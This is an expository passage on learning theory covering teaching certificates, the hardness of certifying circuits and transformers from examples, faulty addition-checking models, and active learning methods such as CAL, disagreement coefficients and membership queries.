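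Whether average accuracy is enough probably depends mainly on how much rare errors matter. György and colleagues say that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable if they could be catastrophic. Rare errors also accumulate over long chains of reasoning. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 1,000-step deduction is right only 37 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks average accuracy is enough can reply that many mistakes do little harm, and that a system can catch others by checking its work. That reply seems sufficient for a short task where failure is tolerable.

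György and colleagues' most outdated premise is their June 2025 claim that even the most advanced systems "regularly and consistently falter" on easy deductive problems, which they said made those systems unfit for sound reasoning. Their evidence came from models of that time or earlier, including a 2024 test in which GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6 per cent of travel-planning problems. They granted that newer models often fixed the reported failures, but pointed out that people kept finding similar ones. Such results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) presents eight proofs that programs extracted from trained networks carry out an algorithm exactly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. Evidently, a model can produce sound deductions without being exact on every input.

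A high score on a sample doesn't show that a model has learned the exact rule. György and colleagues trained a transformer on logic puzzles from one random generator and tested it on puzzles from another. Including the intermediate reasoning steps in the training data greatly improved its accuracy, to 100 per cent on puzzles from the first generator and 99.9 per cent on puzzles from the second. Since it still made errors on the second set, its perfect score on the first was evidently not proof that it had learned an exact rule.

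One objection is that nobody could confirm that a system had achieved exactness. Checking a network that compares two 20-bit numbers could require running it on all 2^40 inputs, about 1.1 trillion. György and colleagues reply that exactness can be a useful aim even if it is hard to verify, and that methods for proving properties of networks may improve.

Another objection is that learning needn't be exact if a conventional program does the final checking. In AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, a learned component searches for proofs and a proof checker rejects the wrong ones, so the learned component's mistakes only waste time. György and colleagues respond that this works only if the problem is in formal notation, and that a learned translator into that notation would have to be flawless. They cite a 2025 system that translated correctly 76 per cent of the time on familiar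 kinds of problem and 46 per cent on others. The objection does seem to hold when the problem is formal from the start.

There is now better evidence that exact learning is possible, at least for well-defined algorithms. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) takes up György and colleagues' proposal and proves that infinitely wide networks of a certain type can learn some algorithms exactly if the size or structure of the graphs is limited.

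Papazov and colleagues trained small networks that move around a grid, reading and writing symbols. The training data recorded every symbol a correct program read or wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state. After training on 25 such traces of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, networks of three different designs added 5,000-digit numbers correctly. The longest of these tests took about 50 million steps, so even an error rate of one in a billion per step would have given a 5 per cent chance of failure. Papazov and colleagues report that earlier transformers trained on arithmetic were accurate only up to two to seven times their training length, even with specially formatted inputs, and that their accuracy fell quickly beyond that.

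The short traces did not determine the rule. Papazov and colleagues constructed a wrong program that reproduces every correct trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct program. No number of short examples would rule it out, because the two programs disagree with probability zero on the training distribution. Longer tests don't solve the problem in general either. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find, for any two such programs, a length such that agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on every input.

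For one of the three designs and a variant of it, Papazov and colleagues established exactness by extracting small finite-state machines from trained networks and proving by induction that these machines carry out the intended algorithms on inputs of any length. For the networks themselves, the guarantee depends on further assumptions, such as that their internal states never drift too far from those of the extracted machines. They tested these assumptions but did not prove them.

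## The smallest set of examples that singles out one hypothesis

Random examples are an inefficient way to identify a hypothesis because most of them fall where the remaining candidates agree. Someone who already knows the ground truth can choose examples where they disagree. Picking the right one of the two rules for comparing 20-bit numbers with 95 per cent probability took about 2.4 million random examples, but a single labelled pair of equal numbers is enough to tell the rules apart.

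A *certificate* for a hypothesis, also called a teaching set, is a set of labelled examples that no other function in the class fits. The *certificate size* is the number of examples in the smallest certificate, and the *teaching dimension* of a class is the largest certificate size of any function in it. According to Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, three groups independently introduced the idea in the 1990s as a model of a teacher choosing examples for a student.

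Certificate size depends on the class as well as the hypothesis. In the four-bit example, the ground truth is that the label equals the first bit. Among the four single-bit rules, the example 1000 with label 1 is a certificate by itself, because the other three rules label it 0. Among the threshold rules, the smallest certificate has two examples, 0111 with label 0 and 1000 with label 1. Among all Boolean functions, the smallest certificate has all 16 inputs with their labels, because for each input some function differs from the ground truth only on that input.

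A smallest certificate can be hard to find even when the ground truth is known. Each example eliminates some rival hypotheses, and the certificate must eliminate all of them. Finding the fewest examples that do this is a form of the *set cover* problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that finding the fewest examples is NP-complete when they need only settle the answer to one question. For infinite classes, *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a given function has a finite certificate.

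### Easy and hard functions in the same class

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs. The class contains the function that labels every input 0 and, for each input, a function that labels only that input 1. Each of these single-input functions has a certificate of one example, its own input with label 1. The all-zero function needs all 1,000 inputs, because each example labelled 0 rules out only one other function. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, although the average certificate size is just under 2.

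The VC dimension of this class is 1, since no function gives the label 1 to two inputs. Approximate learning is trivial if all inputs are equally likely, because any two functions in the class disagree on at most two inputs in a thousand.

Moran and colleagues use this class to argue that the hardest member can be a misleading measure of how hard a class is to teach. They describe an alternative, the *recursive teaching dimension*, which is based on teaching the class in layers. The first layer contains the functions with the smallest certificates, the second contains those with the smallest certificates among the functions that remain, and so on. Here the first layer contains all the single-input functions, so the all-zero function is alone in the second layer and needs no examples. A student who knows this order can conclude from an empty list of examples that every label is 0, because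 a teacher with any other function in mind would have shown the input labelled 1. The recursive teaching dimension of this class is 1.

Linear rules show the same contrast. On 40-bit strings, the rule that always outputs 0 and the rule that outputs 1 only for the all-0 string differ on one input, and separating them with random examples took at least 550 billion labels. The second rule has a certificate of 41 examples: the all-0 string with label 1, and the 40 strings containing a single 1, each with label 0. These labels force every bit to have a negative weight, so every string with more 1s must also get the label 0. The certificate for the always-0 rule must include all 1.1 trillion strings, because for each string, some linear rule gives the label 1 to that string alone. Such large certificates are unusual. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy,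 2025) credits Thomas Cover's 1965 work with showing that the average certificate size for linear rules is only of order d, the number of input variables.

### Every finite class has an easy member

In any finite class H, at least one hypothesis has a certificate of at most log₂|H| examples. To find such a hypothesis, we start with the whole class and pick an input on which two hypotheses disagree. We give that input the label that fewer hypotheses predict and discard the hypotheses that predict the other label, which leaves at most half of the class. Repeating this leaves a single hypothesis after at most log₂|H| steps, and the labeled examples from those steps are a certificate for it.

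For the 3.5 billion conjunctions on 20 bits, the log₂|H| bound guarantees that some conjunction has a certificate of at most 31 examples. The bound does not apply to a conjunction chosen in advance, because the procedure determines which hypothesis survives. For all Boolean functions on four bits, log₂|H| is 16, which is also the number of examples needed to label every input.

Every finite class of VC dimension d, whatever its size, has a hypothesis with a certificate of at most order d² examples, according to a 2017 result that Compton and colleagues cite. When d is 1, one example is enough for some hypothesis, as in the class of single-input functions. Hans Simon and Sandra Zilles conjectured in 2015 that the recursive teaching dimension is at most of order d, which would imply that order d examples are enough for some hypothesis in every such class. Moran and colleagues interpret the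 question as whether exact teaching is much harder than approximate learning.

A natural approach to the conjecture is to choose each example to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Compton and colleagues construct classes of upright rectangles, with VC dimension at most 4, for which this method produces a certificate of size proportional to log|H|, even though some rectangle has a much smaller one. Choosing a few examples at a time doesn't solve the problem either, unless the number chosen together grows in proportion to d.

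### Teaching a learner that picks one fit

For thresholds on a continuous line, no finite set of examples singles out one cut-off, unless that cut-off lies beyond the ends of the line. Even a teacher who knows the cut-off cannot rule out all the others, because any finite set of examples leaves a gap in which every cut-off fits the labels.

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, point out that practical learners are often easier to teach because they choose one perfect fit in a predictable way. A support vector machine (SVM), for example, chooses the boundary with the maximum margin. Two examples with opposite labels, at equal distances on either side of the correct cut-off, make the SVM choose exactly that cut-off, even though the other cut-offs between them also fit both examples.

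Teaching exact parameters can take more examples than teaching a boundary, because multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number leaves the boundary unchanged. For an SVM whose boundary passes through the origin, Liu and Zhu show that one example is enough to teach the boundary. The number needed to teach the parameters grows with the squared norm of the parameter vector, because SVM training penalizes large parameters and it takes more examples to outweigh a larger penalty.

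György and colleagues prove a similar result for d-bit inputs. For any linear rule, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples (82 for 40 bits) from which the maximum-margin classifier learns the rule exactly. The direction of the classifier's boundary is a weighted sum of differences between pairs of examples on the edges of the margin, one labelled 1 and the other labelled 0. Carathéodory's theorem implies that d + 1 of these differences are enough, and each involves two examples.

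Other linear rules may fit these 82 examples, so they are usually not a certificate. They are enough only for a learner that picks the maximum-margin fit, and György and colleagues expect that a multilayer perceptron would learn very poorly from such a small set. A tester who doesn't know which fit a learner will pick must rule out every other hypothesis in the class.

### One extra gate

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples it takes to single out the ground truth when the class is only slightly larger than it needs to be. Its lower bounds rest on the *disjoint-disagreement principle*. If the class contains k rivals to the ground truth, each wrong on at least one input, and no two are wrong on the same input, then every certificate has at least k examples. An example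 eliminates a rival only if the rival is wrong on it, so each example eliminates at most one of the k. With fewer than k examples, at least one rival still fits.

They apply this to circuits of *threshold gates*. Such a gate multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set threshold. The *depth* of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Take any function that a circuit with s gates and a depth of at least 2 can compute, and compare it with all the functions that circuits with one more gate and the same depth can compute. The rivals come from the following construction:

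1. Choose t of the n input bits. Their 2^t possible patterns divide the inputs into 2^t blocks.
2. For one of these patterns, add a gate that outputs 1 only on that block. For the pattern 101, the gate adds the first and third bits, subtracts the second and checks whether the total is at least 2.
3. Connect the new gate to the output gate with a weight so large that it outweighs everything else. If the weight is positive, the circuit outputs 1 on the whole block, and if it is negative, 0. Outside the block, the circuit works as before.
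4. Choose the sign that makes the circuit wrong on at least half of the block.

Repeating this for each pattern gives 2^t rivals whose errors lie in separate blocks, so every certificate has at least 2^t examples. If t equals n, each block is a single input, and the only certificate contains all 2^n inputs. Choosing each example after seeing the previous labels does not help, because the examples that eliminate every rival are a certificate.

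This holds for every function in the smaller class, including those that were easy to certify before. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give the example of a function, computable with two gates, that outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1 or all of them are. Its smallest certificate against all other two-gate circuits of depth 2 consists of the strings in which none, one, two, all but one or all of the bits are 1. None of these strings can be left out, because for each there is a two-gate circuit that is wrong only on that string. The table shows what happens when the class also includes circuits with a third gate.

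| Input bits | Certificate size among two-gate circuits | Certificate size among three-gate circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 232 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 862 | 1.1 trillion |

A tester who labels the 862 examples can therefore be certain about a circuit with two gates, but not about one with a third gate that may do nothing. The halving argument still applies to the larger class, so that class also contains functions with small certificates. Those functions must need the third gate, because every function that two gates can compute is hard to certify in the larger class.

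Other circuits need somewhat more spare capacity. With AND and OR gates that accept any number of inputs, two extra gates and one extra layer are enough for the same bound. If each gate accepts at most two inputs, recognizing a pattern takes many gates, so the bound grows with the number of extra gates, k. With a little extra depth, it is about 2^(k/4), up to 2^n. With 40 extra gates, for example, a certificate needs at least 1,024 examples.

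### The transformer version

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same kind of result for a simplified transformer. In a transformer, each position in the input has a list of numbers that the layers update, and *attention heads* move information between positions. The simplified heads score each position and average the information from only the highest-scoring positions. Heads in practical transformers usually take a weighted average over many positions.

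The larger class has one extra head in the last layer and six extra numbers per position, with the same number of layers and the same numerical precision. To detect a chosen pattern, the extra head gives a score of 0 to positions outside the pattern, 1 to positions in the pattern that match it and 2 to those that don't. If any position mismatches, the head attends only to the mismatches and outputs 0. If every chosen position matches, it attends only to those positions and outputs 1. The transformer's last step then uses this output to override its answer, as the large weight did in the circuit. It therefore takes at least 2^t examples to single out any function of the original transformer within the larger class, for any t up to the number of input bits.

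Some of these functions have much smaller certificates in the original class. A transformer with P parameters, each stored with p bits of precision, can compute at most about 2^(Pp) different functions, so by the halving argument at least one of them has a certificate of order Pp. If the parameter count grows polynomially with the input length n, this certificate is exponentially smaller than 2^n.

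The theorem compares a fixed architecture with one only slightly larger, so it does not require an enormous network. But it assumes that the tester can see only inputs and outputs. Someone who could inspect the circuit would notice a spare gate connected to the output with a huge weight.

### Allowing some mistakes

Requiring only approximate correctness helps if the tolerance is a fixed fraction of all inputs. Suppose every function that fits the examples must be wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs. A rival that is wrong on half of a small block is then within the tolerance, so the construction needs blocks large enough that half of one exceeds 1 per cent of all inputs. It can use at most 32 such blocks, so its lower bound is only 32 examples, however long the inputs are. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis note that a certificate of order ln|H|/ε is enough for a tolerance of ε, as in the bound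 for random examples. For circuits and transformers of moderate size, this number grows only polynomially with the input length.

However, a tolerance of 1 per cent on 40-bit strings allows about 11 billion mistakes, which gives little assurance if someone may search for the inputs where the system fails. If the tolerance is instead a fixed number of mistakes, the certificate stays very large. Allowing up to 1,000 mistakes reduces the lower bound from 1.1 trillion examples to 537 million, since the tester can ignore only rivals with small blocks.

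### Faulty adders that nobody designed

One objection to these results is that training may never produce the rival hypotheses used in the proofs. A network could learn to add correctly except when the first number is 613, but nothing in ordinary training data would lead it to learn that exception. If training produces only a small part of the class, a certificate has to rule out only the rivals in that part, so it might be short.

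Back de Luca and Fountoulakis examined this by training transformers to check additions. Each input was two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, which the model had to accept if it was correct and reject otherwise. Each wrong sum differed from the correct one in a single bit. The researchers trained 150 models for each of n = 8, 10 and 12, with about 205,000 parameters per model. During training, the models also received the correct digits and carries for each column, which should make the real procedure easier to learn.

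The researchers accepted a model only when it made no mistakes on two fixed checks, one with pairs of numbers from the training data and one with pairs from a separate validation set. At 10 bits, each check had 240,000 examples. The table shows how the accepted models then performed on the quarter of all number pairs that the researchers had held back.

| Bits per number | Test examples | Faulty models out of 150 | Median errors per faulty model | Fewest test examples that expose them all |
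|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

The checks were likely to miss these faults. A 10-bit model with five errors, the median number, is wrong on about 1.6 test examples in a million, so it would pass a random check of 240,000 examples about two times in three.

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models were wrong on the same test example, so the smallest set that exposes all ten contains ten examples, one error from each model. Choosing those ten requires already knowing where the errors are. A random sample from the test set must contain 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7 per cent of the set, to have a 95 per cent chance of exposing all ten models. The sample must be this large mainly because one model made only one error, and a random sample must contain 95 per cent of the set to have a 95 per cent chance of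 including a particular example.

Searching where errors are common helps only partly. The researchers tried a smaller set containing, for each pair of numbers, the correct sum and the three wrong sums produced by flipping one of its three highest bits. At 10 bits, this set had a third of the test examples but 90 per cent of those that at least one model got wrong. But some models made only one error in the set, so a 95 per cent chance of exposing every model with an error there still required drawing at least 95 per cent of it. At 12 bits, one faulty model made no errors in the smaller set.

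The trained models were harder to expose with random examples than the artificial rivals in the proof. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also built a two-gate circuit that checks additions, and used a third gate to create rivals that accept any sum when the first number has a particular value. At 10 bits there are 1,024 such rivals, so a certificate needs at least 1,024 examples. But each rival is wrong on about one input in a thousand, and by the union bound, about 10,200 random examples are enough for a 95 per cent chance of exposing all of them.

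The experiment answers part of the objection by showing that ordinary training can produce models that pass extensive checks and still make rare mistakes, and that different training runs can leave different mistakes. The experiment does not show that certificates for the functions training produces grow exponentially with the length of the input, because the numbers in the last column of the table cannot exceed the number of faulty models, which is at most 150.

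When errors are this rare, we would also expect different models to make different ones by chance. The ten faulty models at 10 bits made 72 errors in total, and if these had fallen at random among more than three million examples, almost certainly no two models would have shared one. The overlap at 12 bits is more informative, because the 44 faulty models erred on 2,515 different examples and random errors would probably not have overlapped there either, yet 40 examples were enough to expose all 44 models. Some inputs may therefore be difficult for many models. If so, a test set built from the errors of earlier models could expose many faulty later models, but testing this would take far more than 150 training runs.

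The rise from one faulty model to 44 is also hard to interpret, because the 12-bit test set was 358 times as large as the 8-bit one and could reveal much rarer errors. The median error rate among faulty models fell from about 12 in a million to 0.3 in a million. A perfect test score also doesn't prove that the other models are exact. At 10 bits, the test set contained 0.15 per cent of all possible inputs, and it included no wrong sums that differed from the right one in more than one bit.

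Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier in general. To certify a trained network with only a few examples, a tester would need to prove that training cannot produce any rival hypothesis that also fits those examples.

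## Letting the learner choose which inputs are labelled

A teacher who knows the ground truth can pick out a short certificate, but a learner usually has no such teacher. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, using each label to decide which one to request next, and tries to shrink the version space with as few labels as possible. If only one hypothesis is left at the end, the labels form a certificate for it, so exact identification can't take fewer labels than that hypothesis's smallest certificate.

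Usually the learner chooses from a *pool* of natural inputs. This makes sense when inputs are much easier to collect than to label. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives the example of speech recognition, where speech is easy to record but a person has to mark where each sound begins and ends.

### Binary search for a threshold

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ground truth is a threshold, and the learner tolerates an error of 0.1 per cent. By the earlier two-strip argument, labelling 3,689 randomly drawn inputs is enough for a 95 per cent chance of success.

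A learner that chooses its inputs starts by requesting the label of 0.5. If the label is 1, the cut-off is at 0.5 or below, and otherwise it is above. The learner then requests the label of the midpoint of the remaining gap, and repeats this step. Each label halves the gap, so after ten labels it is 1/1,024 wide, and every cut-off inside it has an error below 0.1 per cent.

A learner that doesn't know how the inputs are distributed can draw 3,689 unlabelled inputs, sort them and use binary search to find where the labels change from 0 to 1. There are 3,690 possible places, so 12 labels are enough. The learner can infer the other 3,677, which gives it the same guarantee as labelling the whole pool.

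Halving the error takes twice as many labels when the inputs are chosen at random, but only one more label with binary search. Binary search still can't locate the cut-off on a continuous line exactly, but 30 labels narrow it down to less than a billionth of the starting interval.

### A short interval can hide anywhere

Intervals are only slightly more complicated than thresholds, but most of the saving from choosing inputs disappears. Suppose the ground truth is one of 500 intervals that lie side by side, each covering 0.2 per cent of the line. The tolerance is again 0.1 per cent. A learner that answers 0 everywhere is wrong on 0.2 per cent of inputs, and one that picks the wrong interval is wrong on 0.4 per cent, so the learner has to find the right interval.

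A label of 0 eliminates only the interval that contains the input. A learner that chooses its inputs needs 499 labels in the worst case, and about 475 for a 95 per cent chance of success. With randomly chosen inputs, it needs about 1,500 labels for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the interval labelled 1 at least once. Choosing the inputs reduces the number of labels by a factor of about three, compared with a factor of hundreds for thresholds. Halving the tolerance and the width of the intervals doubles the number of labels needed with either method.

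The only hard part is finding the first input with label 1. After that, the learner can find both ends of the interval by binary search, using at most 22 more labels. If the interval covers a fifth of the line, random guessing takes five labels on average to hit it, so the whole task takes fewer than 30 on average.

The number of labels needed to find the interval depends on its width and stops growing once the tolerance is much smaller than that width. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves a general result of this kind for noise-free labels. For any class of finite VC dimension, any method that learns from the labels of randomly drawn inputs can be turned into an active one that needs fewer labels once the tolerance is small enough. This holds for every distribution and ground truth, apart from trivial cases, but how small the tolerance must be depends on the ground truth, which the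 learner doesn't know.

### The CAL algorithm

Binary search relies on the inputs having an order. In 1994, David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner proposed a method for any hypothesis class, now called CAL after their initials. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole class as the version space.
2. Draw an input at random, without its label.
3. If any two hypotheses in the version space disagree on this input, request the label and remove every hypothesis that gets it wrong.
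4. If they all agree, use the label they agree on. In the realizable setting this label must be right, because the ground truth is still in the version space.
5. Return to step 2.

In the four-bit example with threshold rules, CAL would request a label only for 0110 or 0111, where the remaining cut-offs disagree.

CAL does nearly as well as binary search on thresholds, even though it doesn't look for the most informative input. A new input falls in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier input on the same side. The first input on each side always falls in the gap, the second has a one-half chance, the third one-third, and so on. If 3,689 inputs arrive and the cut-off is in the middle, these chances add up to about 16 labels on average across both sides, compared with 12 for binary search.

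The version space is usually far too large to store, but the learner can decide which labels to request without storing it. Tosh describes the standard solution in *Active learning*. It needs only a program that finds a hypothesis fitting all the labels it is given or reports that none exists. For each new input, the learner runs this program twice on the labels so far, once with the new input labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1. If both runs find a fit, hypotheses in the version space disagree about the input, so the learner requests its label. If only one run finds a fit, the learner uses the label from that run without requesting it.

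This takes two training runs for each unlabelled input, and it is slow for classes where finding a perfect fit is NP-hard. It also saves no labels when the class is too rich. In the class of all Boolean functions, the hypotheses in the version space disagree on every unlabelled input, so CAL requests every label. The same happens with the functions a large network can compute, if the network can fit any labelling of the pool.

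In *generalized binary search*, the learner requests the label of the input that splits the version space most evenly, so that either answer removes nearly half of it. Tosh cites a 2004 theorem by Dasgupta which implies that, if all hypotheses in a finite class H are equally likely, the average number of labels is at most 4 ln|H| times the smallest possible average. For conjunctions on 20 bits, that factor is about 88. Estimating how evenly an input splits the version space requires drawing random hypotheses from that space, which can be harder than finding one hypothesis that fits the labels perfectly.

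### The disagreement coefficient

The *region of disagreement* of a set of hypotheses consists of the inputs on which at least two of them differ. CAL requests a label exactly when an input falls in the region of disagreement of its version space, so the number of requests depends on how fast this region shrinks.

The hypotheses in a version space can all be accurate and still disagree with one another on almost every input, if each is wrong in a different place. The *disagreement coefficient*, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how widespread this disagreement can be relative to the hypotheses' error. Among all hypotheses that disagree with the ground truth on at most a fraction r of inputs, let P(r) be the probability that at least two disagree on a randomly drawn input. The coefficient θ is the largest value of P(r)/r over all r.

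For thresholds, the hypotheses within r of the ground truth are the cut-offs separated from it by a probability of at most r. They disagree only on a strip of probability r on each side of the ground truth, so P(r) is at most 2r, and θ is 2.

Tosh derives a bound on the labels that CAL requests as follows:

1. After t inputs, CAL has a correct label for each of them, either requested or inferred. They are therefore an ordinary random sample, and the classical bound applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the version space has an error of at most r, where r is of order (d ln t + ln(t/δ))/t.
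2. CAL requests the next label only if the input falls in the region of disagreement of these hypotheses. The probability of this is at most θr.
3. Adding up θr over the first n inputs gives a number of requests of order θ(d ln n + ln(1/δ)) ln n, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is about ln n.
4. An error of ε takes n of order d/ε, ignoring logarithms. The number of unlabelled inputs therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with powers of ln(1/ε).

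Dasgupta gives a sharper version, of order θd ln(1/ε), up to smaller logarithmic factors.

For an interval that covers a fraction w of evenly spread inputs, θ is the larger of 1/w and 4. The 1/w comes from values of r just above w, where the region of disagreement is the whole line because a very short interval anywhere on it disagrees with the ground truth on little more than w of the inputs. If w is 0.2 per cent, θ is 500, the number of hiding places in the earlier example. When r is below w, every remaining interval overlaps the true one and the region has probability at most 4r, which gives the 4. Dasgupta describes the result as two phases, a possibly slow search for the interval and then a fast search for its ends.

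Linear boundaries through the origin are easier. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions, θ is at most √k, so the logarithmic rate holds.

### When a logarithmic cost is possible for every distribution

The disagreement coefficient depends on the distribution and the ground truth. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) studies how many labels the best active learner needs in the worst case over both, with unlimited unlabelled inputs and no noise. This number depends on the star number s, which also determined whether arbitrary perfect fits need an extra logarithmic factor. If s is finite, the learner needs at most on the order of s ln(1/ε) labels. If s is infinite, it needs at least on the order of 1/ε, which is no better than labelling randomly drawn inputs, apart from slower-growing factors.

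The lower bound generalizes the hidden interval example. By the definition of s, there are s inputs and a fixed hypothesis such that, for each input, some other hypothesis disagrees with the fixed one on that input and agrees with it on the others. If about 1/ε of these inputs (or all s, if there are fewer) are equally likely, and nearly every label agrees with the fixed hypothesis, then each such label eliminates only one rival. The learner therefore has to check most of the equally likely inputs.

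Hanneke and Yang also prove that the largest value of the disagreement coefficient over all distributions equals the star number. Both are 2 for thresholds. Most familiar classes have an infinite star number, including intervals, upright rectangles and linear boundaries. Ruling out short intervals in advance can make the star number finite. For example, if the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and every interval in the class is at least 0.1 long, the star number is between 20 and 22.

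### Decision trees

A *decision tree* labels an input by applying a series of tests to its features, such as whether the third feature is above 7. Each result leads to another test or to a label. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bound on the disagreement coefficient for decision trees. For n inputs that fill a regular grid, and trees of height at most d, the coefficient is at most of order (ln n)^d. The number of labels needed then grows only with powers of ln n.

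The result requires that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice. If repeats are allowed, a path can test whether a feature is at least 7 and then whether it is at most 7, which picks out a single value, as a short interval does. The coefficient then grows at least as fast as n^(1/k), where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of features. For a million inputs with two features, this lower bound is 1,000, ignoring constants.

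The guarantee also depends on the inputs forming a grid. If they all lie on a diagonal instead, so that each input has the same value for every feature, a tree can pick out a single input by testing two different features. The coefficient is then at least of order n, which makes the guarantee useless.

Even under both assumptions, the bound guarantees fewer labels than labelling everything only when the dataset is enormous. It contains the factor (ln n)^(2d+2), which is about seven million for trees of height 2 and a million inputs, whereas labelling every input would take only a million labels.

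Soltani Moakhar and colleagues give a learner that finds a tree making at most 1 + ε times as many mistakes on the dataset as the best tree, without assuming that any tree fits perfectly. If some tree does fit all n labels, the best tree makes zero mistakes, so the learner's tree also makes zero.

### Wrong labels, and classes that omit the truth

CAL depends on every label being right. One wrong label removes the ground truth from the version space, and CAL then infers further labels from the hypotheses that remain.

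If errors are independent, the learner can overcome them by labelling several inputs at each step, which takes only modestly more labels. Suppose 10 per cent of labels are wrong and the learner is searching for a threshold to within 0.1 per cent. It can divide the line into 1,000 strips and run a binary search over them. In each strip it visits, it labels seven inputs and takes the majority. The majority is wrong about 0.27 per cent of the time, so all ten steps succeed with a probability of about 97 per cent. The search takes 70 labels instead of ten, which is still far fewer than random labelling needs. The learner uses different inputs from the same strip because relabelling one input might only repeat the same mistake. Hanneke and Yang prove that, for any class with a finite star number, the number of labels still grows only with powers of ln(1/ε) if each label's probability of being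 wrong stays below a fixed bound that is less than one half.

A class that omits the truth causes more trouble. A common shortcut is to fit one hypothesis to the labels so far and then request the label nearest its boundary. Dasgupta gives an example where this never finds the best threshold. The inputs form four groups along a line, with these shares and labels:

- 45 per cent of inputs, all with label 0
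- 5 per cent, all with label 1
- 5 per cent, with label 0 in the left half and label 1 in the right half
- 45 per cent, all with label 1

The best cut-off lies between the first two groups and has an error of 2.5 per cent. But a small random sample will probably come only from the two large groups, so the first boundary falls near the middle of the line, in the third group. The learner then requests labels only from that group and settles on a cut-off with an error of 5 per cent, however many labels it gets.

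The A² algorithm, which Maria-Florina Balcan, Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford introduced in 2006, adapts CAL to avoid this. It discards a hypothesis only if it makes more mistakes than the best one by a margin that chance couldn't explain, and it requests labels only where the remaining hypotheses disagree. Since it doesn't commit to one boundary early, it doesn't overlook the second group.

How much this saves depends on L*, the error of the best hypothesis in the class. While ε is well above L*, the number of labels can still grow logarithmically. For smaller ε, the best hypothesis's mistakes can all fall among the disputed inputs and leave the labels there almost evenly split. The bias is then only about ε/L*, and detecting it takes about (L*/ε)² labels, multiplied by the VC dimension. With L* at 10 per cent and ε at 0.1 per cent, that is 10,000 times the VC dimension. Random labelling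 takes about L*/ε², or 100,000, times the VC dimension, because most random inputs are not in dispute. Active learning therefore needs about a tenth as many labels, and a 2007 theorem that Tosh cites shows that no active learner can do much better in the worst case.

It was long unclear whether every class benefits even this much, because earlier bounds contained extra factors that could cancel the saving. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed those factors from the leading term. For every class, that term is smaller, by a factor proportional to L*, than the number of random labels needed. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs at most about ln|H| times as many labels as the best possible algorithm.

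Computation is also an obstacle because these methods have to find the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. Dasgupta notes that this is NP-hard for linear boundaries with many inputs. Practical systems usually minimize a smoother loss instead.

Dasgupta tested how well such a cautious learner could do on a linear boundary with ten inputs, where the lowest possible error was 5 per cent. The learner was given the ideal margin for discarding hypotheses, which nobody could compute in practice. It requested fewer than 70 of 500 labels, and after 50 labels it was as accurate as a learner with about 500 random ones. But choosing which inputs to label helped only after the error had fallen to about 8 per cent.

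When no hypothesis fits every label, finding the best one takes many more labels than finding one that is nearly as good. Tao (2026), in *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, studies rules under which increasing a feature can never change the label from 1 to 0. With one feature, these rules are thresholds. Tao proves that finding the threshold with the fewest mistakes on n inputs, with probability above 2/3, takes a number of labels proportional to n, because two thresholds may differ by a single mistake and the label that determines which is better could be almost anywhere. If we accept up to 1 + ε times the smallest number of mistakes, the number of labels needed falls to order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Allowing 10 per cent more mistakes therefore takes on the order of 100 labels, times logarithmic factors, even for a billion inputs.

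### Inventing inputs

So far the learner has chosen among natural inputs. With *membership queries*, which Dana Angluin studied in the 1980s, it can make up any input and ask for its label.

Suppose the rule is a conjunction on 20 bits and the learner has one string with label 1. The learner flips each bit of that string in turn and requests the label of the new string. If the label changes to 0, the conjunction includes that bit with its original value. Otherwise, it doesn't include the bit. Twenty queries therefore identify the conjunction exactly, whereas the counting bound gave about 2,500 random labels for an error of 1 per cent. But if the learner doesn't start with a string labelled 1, it may have to search for one. If the rule fixes all 20 bits, only one string in 1,048,576 has label 1, and each query that returns 0 may eliminate only one such rule.

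*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares the two kinds of choice when the distribution can be anything and the labels contain no noise. The table shows how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks.

| Class | Random labels | Chosen from a pool | Invented inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1/ε | ln(1/ε) | ln(1/ε) |
| Intervals on a line | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |
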